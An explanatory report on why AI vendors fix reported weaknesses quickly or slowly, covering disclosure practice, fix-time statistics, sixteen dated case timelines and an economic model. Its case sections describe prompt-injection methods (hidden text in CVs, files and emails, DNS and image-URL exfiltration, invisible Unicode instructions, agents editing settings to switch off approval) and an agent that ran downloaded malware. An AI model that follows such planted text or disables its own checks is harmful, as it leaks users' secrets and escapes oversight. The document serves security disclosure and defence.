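# Why Known AI Vulnerabilities Go Unfixed and What Speeds Up Repair

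## What a known AI weakness is, and the steps from report to fix

An AI weakness is any reproducible behavior of an AI system that goes against the interests of its maker or its users. For example, a certain wording may get a chatbot to give out instructions that its maker trained it to withhold, or a stranger's message may make an email assistant forward its owner's private mail. A weakness becomes known when somebody reports it to the vendor, the company that makes the product and would have to repair it. Vendors repair some reported weaknesses in days, others after months, and some never.

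"Vulnerability" is a narrower term for a weakness that lets someone break a security property, for instance by reading data they have no right to. Most companies' reporting systems developed around vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and many AI problems don't clearly count as vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, therefore uses "flaw" for the wider category of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone meant harm or suffered it. "Flaw" and "weakness" are used interchangeably here.

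Most of the evidence on how quickly weaknesses get fixed, and nearly all of the procedures for handling reports, also come from ordinary software. Whether either applies to AI depends largely on where the weakness is.

### Code, connections and learned behaviour

A model runs inside conventional software that loads it, shows its answers on a website and stores its conversations in a database. Bugs in that software are ordinary software bugs. One example is the deserialization bug. Loading a model means turning a stored file back into working objects in memory, and some file formats allow the file to contain commands as well as numbers, so a person who opens a file that an attacker has tampered with runs the attacker's program. An engineer can fix this by making the loader accept only numbers. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the main public list of software vulnerabilities, heard from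 its AI working group that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. If so, much of the experience with software bugs applies unchanged, though the Board is bound to see mostly bugs of this kind because it catalogues software vulnerabilities.

A weakness can also lie in how a model is connected to the data it reads or the tools it operates. The standard example is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email, web page or document and the model obeys it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruiting software that uses a model to score each CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. A database can keep commands and data apart because it processes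 them differently, but a language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no such boundary to enforce. David C thinks prompt injection may never go away completely and advises designers to limit the damage, for example by cutting off the model's access to powerful tools while it reads strangers' emails. Designers can make this repair to the connection without changing the model.

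Other weaknesses come from what the model learned in training. Nobody wrote a line of code that produces a given answer, so there is no such line to correct. A jailbreak, for example, is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained or set it to refuse. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon researchers allegedly got Anthropic's Fable 5 model past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic responded by training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that watches the conversation and blocks dangerous exchanges. The new classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, a figure verified by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. That is a good result against one technique, but the model still has the ability, and another wording may get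 through. The classifier is therefore a mitigation, which makes a flaw harder to use, rather than a fix, which removes the flaw, as the repair to the file loader did.

It helps to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections because the victims differ, though Resilient Cyber and many security writers count jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. A chatbot's user is usually the one who jailbreaks it, to get around the maker's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider makes the user's assistant act against the user's interests.

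### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a weakness reports it privately to the vendor first and publishes it later, by agreement or on a set date. This wait, called the embargo, gives the vendor time to build a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Sometimes a coordinator acts as an intermediary between the finder and the vendor. One of the best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, whose published advice comes from handling software cases.

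CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* sets no fixed length for an embargo. Complicated flaws take longer, as do cases that involve many companies. CERT/CC would delay publication if the vendor is making progress in good faith, and publish sooner if the vendor fails to respond or attackers are already using the flaw. Some finders announce a fixed deadline at the start. An embargo doesn't bind attackers who find the same flaw independently.

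Under the rule of thumb in CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a vendor is non-responsive once it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and the agreed publication date has passed. If the two sides never set a date, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. If the vendor declines to act, the finder has no further obligation to it and may publish.

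This process works best for a single flaw that affects only a few vendors. Some jailbreaks work on models from many companies, and Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving AI reports rarely pass them on. The finder has to file a separate report with each organisation, on forms with 7 to 53 fields.

### From receipt to uptake

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Inside a vendor, the process has a few more steps, and a report can stop at any of them.

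The receipt step ends when a person at the vendor confirms having the report. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with four partner agencies, suggests doing this within two to three business days. It also advises vendors to keep these reports out of customer support, where staff may overlook them. Some reports never get that far, because *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors offer no reporting channel. Others may arrive but get no reply. In iGuRu.gr's Greek article *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher claims that a jailbreak of the company's chatbots still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about such errors. This is only one person's account, and outsiders can't tell a lost report from one the vendor is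 quietly working on.

In the acceptance step, the vendor decides whether to accept the report. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* starts with scope, which is the list of products and kinds of flaw for which the vendor takes reports. An analyst then tries to reproduce the flaw. CERT/CC recommends presuming that a report is credible until something disqualifies it, because wasting a little work on a bad report is better than rejecting a real one. It counts against a report if it is vague about the affected product or gives raw output from a testing tool without an attack scenario.

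Reproducing a flaw is harder with AI because the same input can produce different answers on different runs, and the same model reaches people by several routes. Longpre and colleagues point out that developers need the model's version, the access route and the user's location, while most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. As a result, developers can mark a real flaw "could not reproduce." When a report falls out of scope, CERT/CC advises the vendor to repair the flaw anyway if it can, but the vendor can ignore this advice.

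Accepted reports are scored, usually for severity, and the score sets their place in the queue. A report with a low score stays open while more urgent ones go ahead of it, and it can wait indefinitely without anybody deciding against it. Queues are also getting longer. At a July forum on vulnerabilities found with AI, held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public list of vulnerabilities, participants described sharply higher workloads, with many duplicates and false positives among the real findings.

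Assignment ends when a particular team takes the job. Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the forum that identifying the right product or engineering team gets difficult at high volumes. O'Meara was talking about software, and with AI products it can be even harder to tell who should take the job. The hidden line in the CV might be a problem for the company that trained the model, the firm that sells the recruiting software, or the employer who let the model pass candidates without a human check, and each has some reason to blame the others.

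Building the fix ends when a change passes its tests. CISA recommends letting the finder check the change and looking for other flaws of the same class at the same time. Engineers can test a code bug fix by checking whether the old attack still works, but for learned behaviour someone has to decide how rarely an attack must succeed before work can stop. Work can also stop because the team has settled for a mitigation or concluded that a fix would harm the product more than the flaw does.

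Release makes the fix available to users. The vendor should also announce what it repaired. CISA warns against silent fixes, which a vendor ships without mentioning the vulnerability, because customers are far less likely to install them.

A public announcement usually comes with a CVE identifier, a name such as CVE-2004-2761 from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Organisations that the CVE Program has authorised hand these out, and often the organisation is the vendor itself. The identifier lets vendor, customers and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. It doesn't rank the flaw, and it is no proof that a fix exists. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) define a vulnerability by its harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or by the violation of a security policy. They generally leave out attacks that only evade detection, unless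 the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern. Plenty of jailbreaks work by slipping past a detector, so on a plain reading many would get no identifier. NVIDIA goes further and argues that the identifiers suit software components and don't fit models, with a possible exception for models that somebody has deliberately corrupted in training. (The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a separate matter: it would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover in other suppliers' software.)

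The last step is uptake, which ends when the people who run the product have switched to the repaired version. CERT/CC notes that the originating vendor often can't identify or reach downstream companies that built its component into their own products. Those companies' customers then stay exposed to a flaw that the vendor has marked as closed.

### How to measure the delay

Time to fix is the number of days from when the vendor receives a report to when a fix is available to users. It doesn't include the time users take to install the fix, so they can remain exposed for a long time even when the time to fix is short. With AI, both the start and end dates can be hard to establish. If the vendor never acknowledged a report, its records may not show a start date. A mitigation has no obvious end date. For example, anyone measuring the time to fix for the Fable 5 report has to decide whether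 Anthropic's classifier closed the report or only made it less urgent.

Reports that are still open on the day of the count cause a bigger distortion. Suppose Vendor A receives ten reports on one day, and somebody counts the results 200 days later. Vendor A has fixed seven, after 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 40 and 95 days. Those seven took a total of 210 days, so Vendor A can truthfully advertise an average of 30 days. But the other three reports have already been open for 200 days each. Even if Vendor A fixed all three that day, the average over all ten would be (210 + 600) / 10 = 81 days. Since they are still open, the final average will be higher than that, and nobody can calculate it until they are fixed.

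Worse, averaging only the fixed reports makes a vendor look faster when it leaves old reports unfixed. Vendor A's advertised average of 30 days excludes its three old reports. If it fixed them on day 200, the average would rise to 81 days.

The median, the middle value when all ten times are put in order, works better. The fifth report took 30 days and the sixth took 40, so the median is 35. The three open reports will fall at the slow end however long they take, so they can't change it. The median has to include all ten reports, because leaving out the open ones lowers it to 20 days. It also doesn't show how long the slowest fixes take. It would be 35 whether the last three took 201 days or ten years, so the share of reports still open should appear beside it. If a vendor has fixed fewer than half of its reports, the median can't be calculated yet.

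Real reports arrive on different days. Say one of Vendor A's open reports had come in only 35 days before the count, so we can't tell whether it would still have been open on day 40. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes that report for the 35 days it was observed and then drops it. Leaving it out entirely would discard 35 days of evidence that it had not been fixed. Half of Vendor A's reports are still open after day 30. Four are still under observation on day 40, when one of them is fixed, so the share still open falls to 1/2 × 3/4, or 37.5%.

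Researchers use the hazard ratio to compare two vendors, or reports handled under two different conditions. The hazard is the chance that a report still open this morning gets fixed today. It can be roughly estimated as the number of fixes divided by the total days that all the reports spent open. In this example, Vendor B also has ten reports. Nine were fixed after 4, 7, 10, 15, 22, 30, 42, 50 and 70 days, and one was still open at day 200.

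| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed / still open at day 200 | 7 / 3 | 9 / 1 |
| Average of the fixed reports | 30 days | 28 days |
| Median of all ten | 35 days | 26 days |
| Total days spent open | 810 | 450 |
| Fixes per day open | 0.86% | 2.0% |

The hazard ratio is 2.0 / 0.86, or about 2.3, which means that on any given day an open report at Vendor B is about 2.3 times as likely to be fixed as one at Vendor A. The average times for the fixed reports, 28 and 30 days, barely show this difference.

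The rough division assumes that the chance of a fix is the same on day 3 as on day 150, which is seldom true. Cox regression, the standard method, compares reports of the same age and assumes only that the ratio between the two groups' fix rates stays constant as reports age. The estimate is also imprecise with only ten reports per vendor. The 95% confidence interval around 2.3 runs from roughly 0.9 to 6.2, so the two vendors might not differ at all. Even a precise ratio would not explain the difference, since Vendor B may have received easier flaws.

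## How long reported AI weaknesses stay open

Outsiders know how long AI weaknesses stay open mainly from the timelines that finders publish. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published an unusually large set of these in August 2025 and called it the Month of AI Bugs. The 29 posts, listed in the blog's *Wrap Up*, cover assistants and coding agents from about a dozen vendors. A coding agent is a model that reads and changes a programmer's files and runs commands. Rehberger ran much the same tests on each product and sent the reports discussed below between April and July 2025, so the posts allow a fairer comparison between vendors than unrelated cases would.

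In *The Summer of Johann*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reviewed the first 15 posts and noted that every attack began by exposing the model to untrusted content. In a typical demonstration, Rehberger hid instructions in a comment in a source file, then asked the agent to explain the file.

### Repairs that took days or weeks

A coding agent normally asks permission before it runs a command, but it may run commands its maker considers harmless without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code treated `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, as harmless. When `ping` is given a computer's name, it first looks up the internet address for that name. Rehberger planted text that made Claude Code copy a secret key from a file into the name, so the lookup sent the key to Rehberger's server. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Anthropic scored the flaw 7.1 out of 10 for severity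 and reported a fix after 11 days.

Amazon Q Developer had a similar exemption for `find`, a command that searches for files but can also start other programs. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger reports that Amazon fixed this after 13 days, and he infers from the code that it only moved `find` to a group of commands that need approval.

Other agents could change their own permissions. GitHub Copilot could edit a project's settings file without asking, and adding one line to that file turned off every request for approval. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reproduced the attack and said a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem. It released a fix in its August security update, 44 days after Rehberger's report. At least two other researchers had found the same flaw, so Microsoft had probably known about it for longer.

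Rehberger reported much the same flaw in Amazon's newer coding agent, Kiro, on the day Kiro was released. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* says it was fixed by 5 August, and AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) dates the fix to 1 August. Sourcegraph closed the equivalent hole in its agent Amp within a few days, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. Outside Rehberger's series, SC Media reports that Google took 28 days to fix Gemini CLI, a command-line agent that the security firm Tracebit had tricked into running hidden commands.

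All of these weaknesses are in the connection between a model and its tools. Engineers could repair several of them by editing a list or adding a request for approval, without changing the model, which largely explains why the repairs were fast.

### Repairs that took months

Flaws in assistants that search a company's mail and documents have stayed open longer. In EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a stranger's email carried instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering an employee's question, it could put private data into the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Aim Security found the flaw and reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May.

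Google took about five months to fix a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, which Noma Security reported in June 2025 and worked with Google to resolve by November, according to SC Media. A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Personal may have stayed open for eight months or more. The security firm Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025 that a link to Copilot Personal could carry a prompt that ran as soon as the victim clicked, and that could then take data from the victim's Gmail or Google Drive. Microsoft had shipped a fix by 18 August 2026, according to John Hammond's newsletter.

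GitHub took roughly two months to block an attack on Copilot Chat, which researcher Omer Mayraz discovered in June 2025, according to BeyondMachines. GitHub passes images through its own server so that outsiders can't use them to collect data. To get around this, Mayraz prepared an approved image address for every letter and symbol, then had Copilot spell out a secret as a row of invisible images. On 14 August, according to Cyber Security News, GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. This closed the channel but also removed a feature.

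Microsoft and Google run these assistants largely on their own servers, so they didn't have to wait for customers to install a new version. The months of delay must have come before release, though outsiders can't tell whether triaging the report, assigning an owner or engineering the fix took the time.

### Reports that led to no fix

Cognition's Devin is a coding agent that works on its own computer in the cloud, with unrestricted internet access. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes an attack in which Devin read a bug report that mentioned a support tool, followed the link to Rehberger's site and downloaded malware. When the file would not run, Devin gave it permission and ran it. Rehberger reported this on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report a few days later but left questions about a fix unanswered for more than 120 days, and Rehberger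 then published. Two other sets of flaws had the same history. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* covers ways to make Devin send out passwords, and its *AI Kill Chain in Action* covers an attack that opened Devin's files to the whole internet.

Several groups that independently reported vulnerabilities in Windsurf, another coding agent, also had trouble getting a response or a fix. The security company Tenable (2025) reported that Windsurf would fetch a web address without asking the user, which let planted instructions send data out. Tenable suggested that Windsurf ask for approval first, requested updates twice in October, and had no fix to report by its planned publication date. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes a similar leak and eleven weeks without any response. OX Security told Windsurf that its outdated browser code contained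 94 known vulnerabilities, and had received no reply when it published.

Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf too, in May 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's code and used it to build Antigravity. When Antigravity came out in November, Rehberger tried the old attacks and several still worked, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Google began listing the problems publicly as known issues after researchers reported them. An unfixed flaw can therefore persist after the original vendor loses interest in it and end up in another company's product.

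Some flaws stay open because the vendor decides not to fix them. Tenable got GitHub Copilot Chat to follow instructions hidden in a file's name. The vendor replied that a feature for marking projects as trusted should handle this, so Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* states that no fix will come. Other flaws stay open while the vendor stays silent. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a flaw in the coding agent Cursor that was still there more than six months after it was first reported.

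### Sixteen timelines compared

The table lists the dated cases and adds Rehberger's image-loading report on Amp, from Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*. A plus sign means the flaw was still open at the last known date.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Vendor's answer | Fixed | Days open | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amp, own settings | early July 2025 | Prompt repair | no exact date | a few | Embrace The Red |
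| Amp, image loading | 14 June 2025 | Prompt repair | no exact date | unknown | Embrace The Red |
| Claude Code, `ping` | 26 May 2025 | Rated high severity | 6 June 2025 | 11 | Embrace The Red |
| Amazon Q, `find` | 4 July 2025 | Repair, but no CVE | 17 July 2025 | 13 | Embrace The Red |
| Kiro, own settings | 15 July 2025 | Repair, but no CVE | 1 August 2025 | 17 | Embrace The Red, AWS |
| Gemini CLI, hidden commands | 27 June 2025 | Repair | 25 July 2025 | 28 | SC Media |
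| GitHub Copilot, own settings | 29 June 2025 | Already tracking it | 12 August 2025 | 44 | Embrace The Red |
| Copilot Chat, images | June 2025 (discovery) | Switched images off | 14 August 2025 | about 60 | BeyondMachines, Cyber Security News |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | Repair and CVE | May 2025 | about 120 | Aim Security |
| Gemini Enterprise | June 2025 | Worked with finder | by November 2025 | about 150 | SC Media |
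| Copilot Personal, link | December 2025 | Repair and CVE | by 18 August 2026 | up to 260 | Hammond |
| Devin, malware | 6 April 2025 | Receipt, then silence | none by 6 August 2025 | 122+ | Embrace The Red |
| Windsurf, web addresses | 15 July 2025 | No news of a fix | none by 13 October 2025 | 90+ | Tenable |
| Windsurf, leaked keys | 1 August 2025 | None | none by 17 October 2025 | 77+ | HiddenLayer |
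| Windsurf code in Antigravity | May 2025 | Google listed known issues | none by November 2025 | about 180+ | Embrace The Red |
| Copilot Chat, file names | 9 July 2025 | Not a security issue | none planned | no end | Tenable |

The five fixes with exact start and end dates took 23 days on average. But about half of the sixteen flaws were still open after 44 days, and that average excludes all of these slower cases. Vendor A's average had the same problem. The table includes only cases that somebody chose to publish, so it isn't an estimate for the industry. It does show that one AI vendor can repair a serious flaw in under two weeks while another can leave one unfixed for half a year.

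Willison's explanation for the unfixed cases is that a fix would have made most of those tools much less useful. That fits Devin's open internet access. Rehberger advised Cognition to block outgoing connections by default, but an agent that can't reach the internet can't look up documentation or install software. The explanation is weaker for another flaw in Devin and Antigravity, which would both load images from untrusted sites. Sourcegraph promptly removed that flaw from Amp without making the product much less useful, and Rehberger describes the repairs Antigravity needed as relatively simple. For flaws like these, the vendor's priorities probably mattered more than any loss of usefulness.

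Invisible text shows how a weakness can be repaired quickly in a product but remain in many models. Unicode, the standard for digital text, includes "tag" characters that screens don't display but that many models read as ordinary letters. An attacker can use them to hide instructions in an innocent-looking sentence. Rehberger told Sourcegraph on 14 June 2025 that its product Amp obeyed such text, and Sourcegraph quickly repaired it, apparently by cleaning the input before it reached the model. Embrace The Red's post on the flaw, *Amp Code*, adds that Rehberger had told all the major model makers about the behaviour, most of them at least 16 months earlier, and that only OpenAI seemed to have dealt with it in the model or its programming interface.

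Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* (2025) shows that Google's coding agent Jules still followed invisible instructions on 15 August 2025. Antigravity also did in November. Rehberger first reported the behaviour to Google when Gemini was still called Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024. The weakness had therefore been open for at least 21 months by November 2025, and meanwhile each company building on Gemini had to add its own filter.

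Model makers have one quick remedy: they can go back to an older version, provided it lacks the flaw. According to Tenable (2025), Google rolled back the vulnerable model after Tenable reported in April 2025 that Gemini could leak a user's location and saved memories.

### Fix times in ordinary and open-source software

For comparison with ordinary software, *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, which could be an early sign that vendors are overloaded or just noise, since it is based on only 28 cases. Google's Chrome browser is much faster, with a median of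 44 days in 2025 for reports from outside Google.

Chrome is the better comparison for coding agents, because it also updates itself often. The five fixes in the table with exact dates took between 11 and 44 days, so AI vendors that fix this kind of flaw seem to do so at least as fast as Chrome's engineers, though five cases are too few to support a stronger claim. Most of these fixes were also small, while a browser bug can require changes deep in the code.

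For open-source projects, the nearest figures come from the public collections where programmers share packages of code. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) gathers several earlier studies. One found that vulnerabilities in 269 packages from npm, the JavaScript collection, took an average of 11 days to fix. Another examined 1,396 reports on 686 packages from PyPI, the Python collection, and found that maintainers fixed about 41% of the vulnerabilities only after these had become public, with a median delay of two months. A third found that 26.4% of 3,094 vulnerabilities across open-source software had no patch 30 days after disclosure.

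These figures can't be compared directly because some measure time since a report and others measure time since publication. An average of 11 days may also conceal a few packages that took a year. None of the samples was limited to AI projects. Still, programmers get most AI frameworks from PyPI, and a bug in a framework's file loader is similar to one in any other Python package and has a similar sort of maintainer, so it is reasonable to apply the figures to such bugs. The case for applying them to prompt injection is much weaker, because the maintainer may have to redesign what an agent can do.

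Reports about open-source AI products can also stall at the first step. In *Seventeen Vulnerabilities in Omi, Fourteen Days of Silence*, Kazankaya (2026) describes reporting 14 vulnerabilities in Omi, including one that let strangers read users' conversations and an encryption key that anyone could copy from the project's public code. The combined severity score was 10 out of 10. After 14 days, no maintainer had moved the report beyond its initial state. That is well short of CERT/CC's six weeks but longer than Anthropic took to finish the `ping` repair.

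### What gets a public record

If vendors filed a public record for every flaw, outsiders could measure fix times without relying on finders' blogs. Prompt injection flaws would appear under CWE-1427, their category in the Common Weakness Enumeration, which sorts flaws by type. By mid-October 2026, GCVE's public vulnerability database listing for that category, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, held only 19 records.

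Ten of these, all with 2026 identifiers, concern applications and tools. They include the code-hosting service GitLab, Microsoft's Edge browser for iPhones, and nnU-Net, an image-analysis project whose automated assistant followed instructions in strangers' bug reports. None of the ten lists a language model as the affected product, as expected from rules that suit software components. A weakness like the invisible text in Gemini therefore tends to appear only as a flaw in the products around the model.

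The count also misses many prompt injections. The Claude Code flaw is filed under CWE-78 and the Copilot settings flaw, according to GCVE, under CWE-77. Both are older categories for inserting commands into ordinary software. Amazon assigned no identifier for Kiro. For Amazon Q, it asked Rehberger to delay publication for four weeks so that it could assign one, then decided that the attack "first requires system compromise" and assigned none. A search for CWE-1427 would miss all four cases.

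Even a complete set of CVE records wouldn't show how long fixes took, because the format has no required field for the date the vendor received the report. Each record does include the identifier's reservation and publication dates, but the interval between them can be mistaken for the repair time. MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) lists these dates as 12 and 16 August 2025. That interval is four days, but the repair took 11 days and ended ten weeks earlier.

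Records can also come long after a flaw becomes public. A weakness in Context7, a service that supplies coding agents with documentation, became public on 5 March 2026 and received its identifier on 18 August, 166 days later. Some records appear before any repair. The record for MoviePilot, a media program, covers every version up to 3.1.5 and lists no safe version.

### What the dates leave out

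Finders decide which cases the public hears about, so published cases could make repairs look slower or faster than they are. Quick fixes may be missing because a flaw that a vendor repairs in two days is less interesting to write about. Flaws that are still open are also missing when finders honour an embargo. Rehberger, for example, mentions further problems in Antigravity that would stay private until Google fixed them, declined to, or ran out of time. Correcting for this bias would require a vendor's complete list of reports, with the date it received each one.

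Public timelines also miss silent fixes. Amazon fixed the `find` flaw on 17 July 2025 but didn't publish its bulletin, which referred to Rehberger's posts, until 7 October, 82 days later. Without those posts, the date of the fix might never have become public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that in May 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan accused Anthropic of quietly patching a way around the barrier that limits which sites Claude Code can contact. If other vendors quietly patch flaws they find themselves, public timelines undercount repairs, and quick ones may be the easiest to miss.

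The word "fixed" is the least reliable part of the record because it can mean only that a vendor has blocked one demonstration. Amazon's July release made Amazon Q ask before running `find`, but until another release on 29 July, it could still run `ping` and `dig` without asking, and both could leak data. Anthropic had already fixed the `ping` leak in Claude Code by then. Rehberger had also told Microsoft about other files that could let Copilot run programs, but the 44 days in the table cover only the settings file. Google hasn't disclosed how its Gemini Enterprise fix works, so outsiders have even less information with which to judge it. Kiro's fix depends on which mode the customer uses. AWS says in its bulletin that the new version asks for approval in Supervised mode, but doesn't say the same of Autopilot mode, which had the same flaw.

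## What a vendor gains and loses by fixing a flaw

A vendor may leave a flaw open because repairing it would cost the vendor more than it saves. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) describe this choice with a small economic model in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They studied ordinary software, but the model involves only a vendor, a repair and somebody who suffers until the repair arrives, so it applies to AI products too, though finding the right numbers for it is much harder.

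The vendor picks the fix time *t*, in days, that makes its own total cost *V* as small as possible:

*V* = *C*(*t*) + *aL*(*t*)

*C* is the cost of fixing the flaw. It is higher when the vendor rushes, because engineers have to drop other work. *L* is the loss customers suffer while the flaw is unfixed, and it grows the longer the fix takes. The vendor bears only a share, *a*, of that loss, through lost sales, compensation or damage to its reputation.

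The vendor keeps waiting as long as another day saves it more on the repair than it adds to its share of the loss. If that share, *a*, is below 1, the vendor fixes the flaw later than is best for society, which bears the entire loss. Some delay is still better for society than a fix on day one, since a rushed repair uses up work that could have gone into something else.

### A worked example

Suppose that a repair taking *t* days costs the vendor *C* = 3600/*t* and its customers lose *L* = *kt* in the meantime, both in thousands of dollars, where *k* is the customers' loss per day. A 30-day repair then costs $120,000 and a 120-day repair costs $30,000. If customers lose $1,000 a day (*k* = 1) and the vendor bears a quarter of that loss (*a* = 0.25), the vendor's total cost is 3600/*t* + 0.25*t*, which is lowest when 3600/*t*² = 0.25, or at 120 days. In general, the vendor's total cost is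 lowest at *t* = 60/√(*ak*).

Liability for the whole loss would raise *a* to 1 and cut the best time to 60 days. Publishing the flaw could have the same effect on the vendor. If more attackers learn of it and *k* rises to 4, the best time is again 60 days, because *ak* is 1 in both cases. The results for everyone else are very different:

| | *a* | *k* | Vendor's best time | Cost of fixing | Loss from the flaw | Total |
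|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw stays private | 0.25 | 1 | 120 days | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Vendor liable for everything | 1 | 1 | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Finder publishes at once | 0.25 | 4 | 60 days | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Immediate publication halves the fix time but doubles the loss, since each day is four times as harmful. The threat of publication works better here. If the finder promises to publish on day 90, the vendor's best option is to finish that day, before *k* rises, and the loss drops from 120 to 90. The vendor would meet any deadline between 60 and 120 days, but it would miss a 30-day deadline and still take 60 days.

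So far the vendor always fixes the flaw eventually, but it may not if fixing also carries a fixed cost of 50 for testing and release and the product will be withdrawn after 365 days. Fixing the flaw on day 120 then costs the vendor 50 + 30 + 30 = 110, while never fixing it costs 0.25 × 365, or about 91. The vendor therefore leaves the flaw in place, although it costs customers 365 in total. If *k* is 4, never fixing the flaw costs the vendor 365 and fixing it costs 170, so the vendor fixes it.

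This version of the model can explain why similar flaws have such different histories. With *k* at 1, the vendor repairs the flaw only if it bears at least about a third of the loss. The slowest repair it chooses, at that threshold, takes about 105 days, and it repairs the flaw faster if its share is larger. A small change in its share can therefore make the difference between a fix in about 105 days and no fix.

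### Who pays when an AI product fails

The vendor probably bears a larger share of the loss from a hijacked agent than from a jailbreak. If planted text makes a coding agent send out a secret key, the victim is a customer, who can complain, sue or leave. A jailbreak gives the customer what they asked for, and the harm falls on people who aren't customers and so can't leave. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, people have misused Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. The *L* in the model has to include such victims' losses.

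Companies' financial filings give a rough idea of which harms they expect to pay for, because US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 harmful AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, 58% of fraud and manipulation cases, and only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In most of the fraud and manipulation cases, someone had misused the system and the victims of the scam bore the loss.

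This fits the idea that vendors bear less of the harm from misuse, but the evidence is weak. The gap between fraud and system failures is modest, and cyberattacks and weapons, which also involve misuse, were among the best-covered risks. A company may also list a risk in general terms just to protect itself from lawsuits. Still, Meta named prompt injection in its January 2026 annual report as one of the problems its AI agents might cause, so at least one large vendor thinks hijacked agents could cost its investors money.

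Several companies often share the loss from a flaw. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes a California law firm that used an AI tool and had to pay a $31,000 fine for filing a document with invented legal citations. *RealHarm* (2025) reviewed published failures of language-model products and found that almost 90% damaged the reputation of the deployer, the company that put the model in front of the public. That share is unsurprising, because published failures nearly always involve bad publicity. In about a fifth of those cases, the consequences were severe. The parcel company DPD, for example, took its chatbot offline. When the deployer takes the blame, the company that trained the model bears less of the loss and has less reason to fix the flaw.

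How much a vendor loses by leaving a flaw unfixed also depends on how easily customers can switch. A programmer can try another coding agent in an afternoon, while a company whose mail and documents are all with Microsoft can't easily replace Microsoft's assistant. That could help explain why several coding agents got fixes within weeks and office assistants took months. But the vendor of Windsurf, a coding agent with plenty of competitors, left several reports unanswered. Customers can only punish a vendor for a flaw they know about, and switching doesn't help them much if the rival product has the same weakness, as is common with prompt injection.

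### Why waiting can look attractive

The daily loss *k* depends on how many people use the product, what it can reach and how many attackers know about the flaw. For a jailbreak, it also depends on what attackers can already do without the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been dangerous. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell today would add nothing, because every scanner now detects it. The harm from some jailbreaks therefore shrinks even if the vendor does nothing, which gives the vendor a reason to wait.

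A vendor can also leave a flaw for the next model, which it is going to train anyway. Suppose the replacement in the worked example is due in 120 days instead of 365. Even after publication has raised *k* to 4, leaving the flaw costs the vendor only 120, while fixing it costs 170. Frequent new releases can cancel out the effect of publicity.

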